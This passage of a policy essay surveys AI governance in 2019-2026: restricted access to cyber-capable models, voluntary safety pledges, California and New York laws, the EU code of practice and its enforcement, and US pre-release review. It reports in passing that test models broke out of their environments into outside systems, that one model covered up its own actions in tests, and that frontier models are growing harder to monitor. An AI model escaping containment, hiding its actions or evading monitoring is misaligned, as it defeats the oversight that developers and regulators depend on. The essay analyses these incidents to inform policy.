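Revenue probably helps keep the arrangement going. A company that restricts cyber functions can charge the customers it approves, whereas a laboratory that held back a language model in 2019 earned nothing by waiting. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The arrangement is therefore less like the prisoner's dilemma that Abbott and Snidal describe, because a careful company gives up fewer sales.

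Developers that publish open weights cannot follow the practice in this form, since anyone can download the model and try to train its safeguards away. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began only in December 2026. If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, restricted access will have given defenders some extra months but will no longer keep the capability from attackers. The Brown researchers' copy of GPT-2 had a similar effect in 2019.

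### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) sets out the main objection to this arrangement. Security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also need access to the best models, and two private firms decide who gets it. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A small security company outside the programme could lose customers to CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks, which were both in it from the start.

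Anthropic also had business ties to some of the partners it chose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models through their cloud services. According to Axios, selective access also lets the laboratories make money from dangerous capabilities while they consider listing on the stock market. None of this shows that Anthropic favoured anyone, but the company both wrote and applied the criteria, so rejected applicants had no one else to appeal to.

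Anthropic responds that it chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them could do. When one of them fixes a security flaw in a browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer, including people outside Glasswing. The company also supports open-source maintainers, who often have little money for security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help them. As long as the safeguards are too weak for a general release, somebody has to choose which defenders get the model, or none of them will.

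This argument is persuasive for software that many people share, but less so for a hospital that runs its own systems and gains nothing from repairs to other organisations' private code. It also does not justify having the developer choose. Anthropic seemed to recognise this in April, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal home for such projects. That is close to the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021. But in October security teams were still applying to Anthropic. An industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum could take over the selection, though its members sell the models.

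Governments could choose who gets access instead, and Anthropic worked with US officials before it expanded Glasswing in June. But governments have their own interests, and one might favour companies from its own country or keep some flaws secret for its intelligence services. Anthropic's June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, but when the US government let the company restore Mythos 5 after suspending it that summer, a set of US organisations regained access first.

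## Safety pledges convened by governments, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI set its own terms when it held back GPT-2, as did Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Governments have tried to get similar caution from many developers at once by inviting them to sign public promises. US presidents did this at the White House in July 2023 and again on 29 September 2026, and the British and South Korean governments did it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The promises are voluntary and depend on the companies to carry them out. They mostly concern how companies test, protect and release models, not who gets chips.

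### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the first White House pledge: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
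- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, and on safety tests;
- research the risks to society;
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind OpenAI's GPT-4 could release a new model slightly less powerful than GPT-4 without the promises applying to it. In September the White House extended the promises to models more powerful than the company's own best, which closed most of the gap. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. According to Sanger (2026), Ben Buchanan helped write the promises while working at the White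 House.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made in Seoul, go further. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for the level of risk the company would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. If safeguards could not keep a model below these thresholds, the company promised not to develop or release it. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, xAI and most of the large US developers.

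The host governments issued the Seoul text, but each company sets its own thresholds, which are the most important part. Twenty companies had signed by 2025, when METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies that had published a framework with such thresholds.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026 fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its wording. Each company promises four layers of control:

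- monitoring of its models during training and deployment, so that they do not, for example, hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring and controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The reference to training is an important addition. The 2023 pledge aimed mainly to make products safe before public release, but a check just before release comes too late to prevent accidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems while being tested, as PYMNTS recounts.

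Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The Western Journal quotes weaker wording, which commits the companies to work with an external auditor or evaluator, who could visit once a year.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. All except xAI had signed the 2023 pledge. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord therefore leaves out two of the world's main suppliers of cloud computing, both of which had signed in 2023.

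It is unclear who drafted the accord. Sanger notes that many of the executives were already taking the steps it lists. Either the companies strongly influenced the terms, or the White House asked for little they would have refused.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Biden administration | British and South Korean governments | Trump administration |
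| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main promise | Test models, guard weights, report on risks | Publish a framework with risk thresholds | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| Promise to hold back a model | None | Yes, above the company's own thresholds | None |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The accord's deadlines

The 2026 accord has had more follow-up than the 2023 pledge. CNA (2026) reports that members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

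These dates make part of the accord easy to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. Judging whether the auditor is any good will be much harder. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, and PYMNTS adds that companies don't have to publish the results.

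A listed company also chooses and pays its financial auditor, but financial auditors work to common standards and publish an opinion, and regulators can punish them for bad work. Under the accord, the companies have promised to meet and develop standards for safety. Until they do, two auditors could examine the same controls and reach different conclusions without either making an obvious mistake.

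### How well companies kept the 2023 pledge

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises in the 2023 pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the pledge's own words, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then checked each of the 16 companies against the indicators, using evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned one point for each indicator with adequate evidence and none otherwise.

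Two of the researchers separately made all 480 decisions (30 × 16) and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since one indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, a difference of a few points between two companies means little.

The larger differences are harder to dismiss. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, and Apple came last with four, or 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. Each scored at least 66%, and they averaged 74.4%.

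The other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Their printed scores average only about 39%, probably because of a misprint. Changing Adobe's score from 36.7% to 50% would bring the average to 40.7% and fit Adobe's place in the paper's descending list.

Forum membership directly accounts for only 3.3 points of the gap of about 34, because it largely determined who got credit for one indicator, on exchanging information about risks. The Forum has also published guidance on keeping such commitments, which may have helped. Its members are among the richest developers, with more safety staff and more models to write about. All six also signed in July 2023, but the only other company that signed then, Inflection, scored 36.7%, so signing early was evidently not enough for a high score.

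Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.) This matters for release because a thief who copies a model's weights can publish them even if the developer chose not to. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test their models.

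A company could keep its promises and still score low, because the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight headings and could do everything else in private. Companies also have reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how they guard their weights would help thieves. Several of the companies that scored zero on weights also develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that companies could disclose more without weakening security, because at least one company had met each indicator on weights.

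High scores need similar caution, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the same company also did something that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed, so it can't show that the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored well because their practices already fitted the promises.

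OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in the study, and theirs were the models that later broke into other organisations' systems, in 2026. The study measured disclosure, so the incidents don't discredit it, but they show that a company can publish good evidence of its safety work and still lose control of a model.

### How a voluntary promise can bind

President Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. A company that makes a public promise can still face legal action over what it tells its customers, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their choices.

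Suppose a company announces in February 2027 that an outside auditor has found its controls sound, and a hospital buys the company's model partly for that reason. If no audit took place, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The accord's wording would help the FTC, because in it the companies present their controls as a way to build trust with "customers and the public".

The case would be much weaker if the company had made no announcement. Breaking a promise isn't necessarily deceptive, since the company may have meant to keep it, and words such as "robust" are too vague to be clearly false. The legally safest course for a company may therefore be to say as little as possible, which the accord allows because it doesn't require companies to publish results.

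The FTC is also slow to punish. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A delay that long would span many generations of AI models.

On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier, so a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it. The FTC could still compare the companies' older safety statements with what they did. At this stage the investigation is only a request for information, and it may end without any charge.

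State laws provide a more direct route. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the accord, California's governor signed SB 53, which makes much of the Seoul promise legally binding. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not make false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their framework.

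California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers. The fine alone will hardly deter them, but a public lawsuit by the state might.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates similar duties. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois's SB 315 also turns safety promises into legal duties.

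A company covered by SB 53 writes its own framework and doesn't need California's approval to release a model. The law mainly requires the company to follow the framework it wrote. One drawback is that a company that could be sued over a precise threshold has a reason to replace it with a vague one. A later comparison of frameworks from before and after 2026 would show whether companies did so.

### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

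The White House and Seoul pledges put obligations only on companies, but in Paris on 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the same text. President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants, some by video, to continue talks from a G7 meeting in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The US Treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not sign.

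The official lists of signatories differ. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of nine states and nine companies. The Canadian government's list had six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian one. The call remained open to new signatories, which could explain the extra states on the Dutch list but not the absence of Sakana AI.

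BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not joined. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on either list. Microsoft signed in Paris, though it had not signed in Washington.

The companies agreed to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate", and to build ways of shutting down models under their control. The shutdown promise covers training and internal use, which most release norms leave out. The governments agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage and to offer safe channels for whistleblowers. Both sides also committed to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this adds little in a country without such standards.

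Perhaps the most useful promise in the Paris call is to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments that outsiders can verify, and the White House accord contains no comparable promise. A common format is also the kind of standard that Abbott and Snidal consider largely self-enforcing.

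The call is much weaker on open weights. The shutdown promise covers only models within a developer's control, so it doesn't cover downloaded copies. The companies acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, but they say only that they should address it without losing the benefits of openness. Mistral AI and other signatories publish open weights, so a stricter text would probably have had less European support.

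Britain tried an even looser arrangement. In September 2026 King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that brings together leaders from the US and Europe, then ran confidential talks on the wording. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles, published on 4 December, are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

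The ten Dumfries House Principles include requirements that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans always stay in control. Representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Companies took part in the process but appear not to have signed the text, so no one could accuse them of breaking it. Because the talks were confidential, it is hard to tell which passages the companies wrote or removed.

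The king is a head of state, but he cannot direct companies or ministers on AI, and a charity did the practical work. This is a very mild form of orchestration that relies on prestige instead of money. The text could matter more if the British government takes it up. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a global agreement on AI at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The principles, which the leading laboratories helped to shape, would give his negotiators an undemanding starting point.

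### Whether pledges are worth having

Supporters of pledges emphasise speed. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called the accord "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never come. He has a point that diplomacy is slow. Sanger recalls that the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get China to agree to one sentence saying that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The White House, by contrast, had dates for auditors and controls nine weeks after the companies signed.

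But governments can pass domestic laws instead of relying on pledges or treaties. California's legislature introduced and passed SB 53 within a single year, and its duties bind the companies it covers whether or not they agree to them. The relevant comparison for the accord is a federal law, which Congress could pass without China's agreement.

Pledges can also lead to laws. Companies try out a practice, officials learn what is feasible, and legislators then write the practice into law, as California did with published frameworks. Wang and colleagues list this freedom to experiment among the advantages of voluntary measures, along with the chance to align practice across countries with different legal systems. According to the 2026 accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps". A pledge may also survive a change of government better than an executive order. Trump revoked Biden's executive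 order but did not undo the 2023 pledge.

Pledges that survive on paper may still achieve little. The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 pledge, and Wang and colleagues warn that a company can sign and appear to act while changing nothing. Buchanan told Sanger that officials had known in 2023 that promises alone would not be enough, which is why the executive order followed. He thinks the case for federal action is clearer now, and he is not an outsider hostile to the industry, having consulted for Anthropic and other companies.

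In 2023 the pledge was backed by a credible threat of further action, and the order followed three months later. In 2026 the president opposed new regulation and said that the companies would be "policing each other". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The threat of White House intervention, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl call the shadow of hierarchy, was weaker. Pressure on the companies came instead from the states, the FTC, foreign governments and customers alarmed by the summer's incidents.

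Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, makes a similar objection to the Paris call. He doesn't object to its content, but argues in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it will fail without regulators to follow it up. Sanger compares AI with industries where the US government already has such powers, noting that a drug company can't approve its own medicine and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft. Financial supervisors, who can penalise banks that ignore them, already use similar powers over companies that use AI. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to explain how they would defend against AI-driven attacks.

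Regulators would not have prevented every failure of 2026. The companies whose models escaped their test environments did not intend this, and a fine doesn't give engineers a way to contain a model. But penalties can lead a company to spend more on containment and wait longer, both of which competition discourages.

Companies probably find some promises much easier to keep than others because an auditor or a board committee costs a large developer very little, while holding back a finished model can cost it a great deal. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the accord, after the model covered up its own actions in tests. The decision shows that a company will sometimes accept the cost without a law or a new pledge. But OpenAI made that choice alone, and the accord doesn't oblige its rivals to do the same. The signatories promised to fix the problems their auditors find, but not to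 withhold a model until they have.

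## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Companies could decline to sign the White House and Seoul pledges, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes legal duties on any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The Act sets these duties in broad terms. A separate code of practice describes how to meet them, and each company decides whether to adopt the code or prove its compliance some other way. Lawyers call this co-regulation. The legislature sets the duties and penalties, while outside experts and the regulated companies work out much of the detail.

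The Act provided for a code of practice partly because the EU was short of time. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators added general-purpose AI late in the negotiations and left the provisions on it rather vague. The usual process for writing technical standards was too slow to fill the gaps before the duties took effect.

### What the Act requires

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. BLOOM took about four times that. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what the provider of such a model, usually its developer, has to do:

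- keep technical documents on how it trained and tested the model, and hand them to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties. BLOOM's licence may not qualify, because it prohibits certain uses.

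The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class because of its abilities or reach, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the additional duties, which include reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft and attack.

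| Model | Main duties of its provider |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, with open weights and a free licence | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Other general-purpose | The same, plus technical documents for regulators and customers |
| Systemic risk, open or closed | All of the above, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

None of this requires a provider to get the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

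The threshold of 10²⁵ is now low for the largest developers. It is half the compute of GPT-4, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, and about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. At the working speed assumed earlier, Europe's JUPITER supercomputer could reach the threshold in about 12 days, so a successor to BLOOM trained on a public machine could easily fall under the heavier duties. The Commission can change the threshold and is reviewing it.

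### One model at the threshold

Suppose a company in Lyon plans to train a language model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model would cross the threshold after about 13.9 trillion tokens, with 93% of the run complete. But the company has to notify the Commission much earlier, because the Act's two-week deadline starts once the company knows that the model will cross the threshold, and it can work that out from its training plan. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its beginning, state that providers should know in advance for this reason.

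The company might cut the training data to 13 trillion tokens, which would bring the total down to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, so if the company later used another 10²⁴ FLOP to improve the model's reasoning, the total would rise to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Publishing the weights would not exempt the model, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

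A provider could also accept that its model is over the compute threshold but argue that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The argument has to rest on what the model can do. A company whose model lags well behind the leaders might succeed, although it would have to produce much of the evidence that the heavier duties require anyway.

### What a signature is worth

If the argument fails, the Lyon company has to decide whether to sign the code. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is meant for providers of models with systemic risk.

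A company that signs the code can use it to show that it is meeting its duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code and explaining the gaps. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing is probably cheaper for a company without a large legal department.

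The code's legal benefit is limited, however. The Act presumes that providers comply if they follow a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard written for use with EU law. Until such a standard exists, providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create the same presumption. Breaching the code is not an offence in itself. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, but a signatory that departs from the code could still argue that it met the Act's requirements in another way.

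Signatories can leave at any time, and they can decide whether to sign the new version if the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, updates the code. But the Act, as copied on ai-act-law.eu, limits the value of staying out by letting the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to chair and vice-chair four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance.

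More than 1,000 participants contributed to the code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included model developers, small firms, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil-society organisations. Representatives of EU governments also took part. The number of participants is a poor measure of influence, because one might submit a page of comments and another might have a team of lawyers review every draft.

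Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text was due in May but came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Companies therefore had little time to read it before deciding whether to sign.

The March draft had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs had dropped the key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a company had carried out a measure, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. The final safety chapter has ten commitments, partly because the chairs merged some of the earlier ones.

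The list of risks that providers must assess also changed. Earlier drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks that providers need only consider. Civil-society groups objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional, and they seem to have regained some of that protection. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when enforcement began in 2026, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

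Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk, shows how much the final wording leaves open. It requires the provider to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the Lyon company, a board committee might oversee the risks, the head of model development might own them, a risk officer might monitor them, and an internal auditor might check that these arrangements work. The provider must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

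An auditor can easily check whether somebody holds each post, but it is much harder to judge whether a risk culture is healthy. Without performance indicators, the company largely chooses its own evidence. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the code, gives a legal analysis of this one commitment and a detailed checklist for the four responsibilities, which it found most in need of clarification.

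### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The current list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral AI, down from 28 in an earlier copy. Eight organisations are no longer on it and one has been added. The Commission doesn't explain the departures, but all eight organisations were small, so the shorter list probably covers about as much of the market as the longer one did.

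xAI signed only the safety chapter. It has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. According to TechInformed, it accused the rest of the code of "overreach". This is an interesting choice, because the safety chapter contains the most demanding commitments, yet xAI evidently found it easier to accept than the chapters on documents and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. The company said the code was too restrictive and was taking Europe "down the wrong path". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, and none is on the current list.

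Signatories had commercial reasons to join, since they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta did not sign and went on operating in Europe, so the US administration overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But signing the code was less voluntary than signing the White House accord, because a company that turned down the code still had to comply with the law behind it.

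### Too weak or too strong

Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in June 2025, shortly before the code was published, that US firms were weakening it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites their article and concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code and that providers have considerable discretion in how they comply.

The loss of the performance indicators fits this charge but doesn't prove it. The chairs may have dropped them to make a long document usable, and companies were not the only participants who wanted a clearer text. Large developers had more people to spare for four rounds of drafting than most universities or charities. But Meta refused to sign the code, which it would have had little reason to do if large developers had got everything they wanted.

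Companies that think the code exceeds the law can point to commitments such as the one on risk culture. The Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't specify how to divide responsibility among their managers. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *EU AI Act* that the code's extensive obligations, including its guidelines on compliance and audit structures, may conflict with how companies already work.

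Signing the code is voluntary. The law firm Paul, Weiss quotes the code's stated purpose of helping providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". This is correct in law, but in practice the code also sets a standard for companies that refuse to sign, such as Meta, because they may still have to compare their measures with it and justify the differences.

Even so, the charge of overreach seems the weaker of the two. A duty to reduce the risks of a powerful model would mean little if nobody in the company were responsible for it, and a provider with a better method can still propose it. The more serious problem is that much of the wording is so loose that a careful company and a careless one can claim to follow it equally well. The code may therefore require too little on each subject, even if it covers more subjects than companies would like.

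Influencing the text also did not give industry control over the arrangement. The duties and fines come from the Act, so they would remain even if every signatory withdrew from the code. Without the Commission's enforcement of the Act, the code would be just another voluntary pledge. The chairs wrote the terms, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, had to confirm that the code was adequate before companies could rely on it. The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, through which companies apply the code together.

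### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers until a year later. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. Under a new regulation on EUR-Lex, the Commission must specify how the provider has to give it access for an evaluation, whether through an API or to the source code, and it may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

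The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, far more than California can seek for a violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In some requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 other requests went to companies that had neither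 published detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks with the Office.

Although the Office headed these letters "Simple request for information", a model provider risks a fine under Article 101 if it doesn't properly supply the information the Commission has requested. By contrast, Mondaq explains that a company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a finished chatbot, though it can be fined for a misleading answer.

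OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which relays a Euronews report. On 6 November the Office sent both companies more specific questions about the summer's break-ins during testing, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

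The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her remarks.

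That is a serious weakness in a system that depends on what companies declare. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other civil-society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as compute and test results. The AI Office does have help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. This is probably not enough to check the work of companies with far more staff and computing power.

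OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

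A case would depend partly on whether the Act covers tests at all. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the break-ins could instead count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's position looks stronger for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the EU's rules would have the same gap for internal use as most voluntary release norms.

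## US government review before release, 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can release a model without the Commission's approval. The United States had no comparable federal law in 2026, only voluntary agreements that let the government test some companies' models. In June, however, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model to a small group. Officials relied on existing export powers and on the companies' wish to avoid conflict with the government.

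### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had carried out more than 40 assessments. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before a model's release as well as wider research.

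CAISI has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on companies volunteering their models. The government can still change what it asks for. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed, perhaps because testing is a small burden and a good result from a government laboratory is useful to them.

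The number of assessments doesn't show how many changed a release. If CAISI found something alarming, it could tell the company and other officials but do little more.

### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending computer systems. For example, it sets up a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3 covers the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review process.

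The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then:

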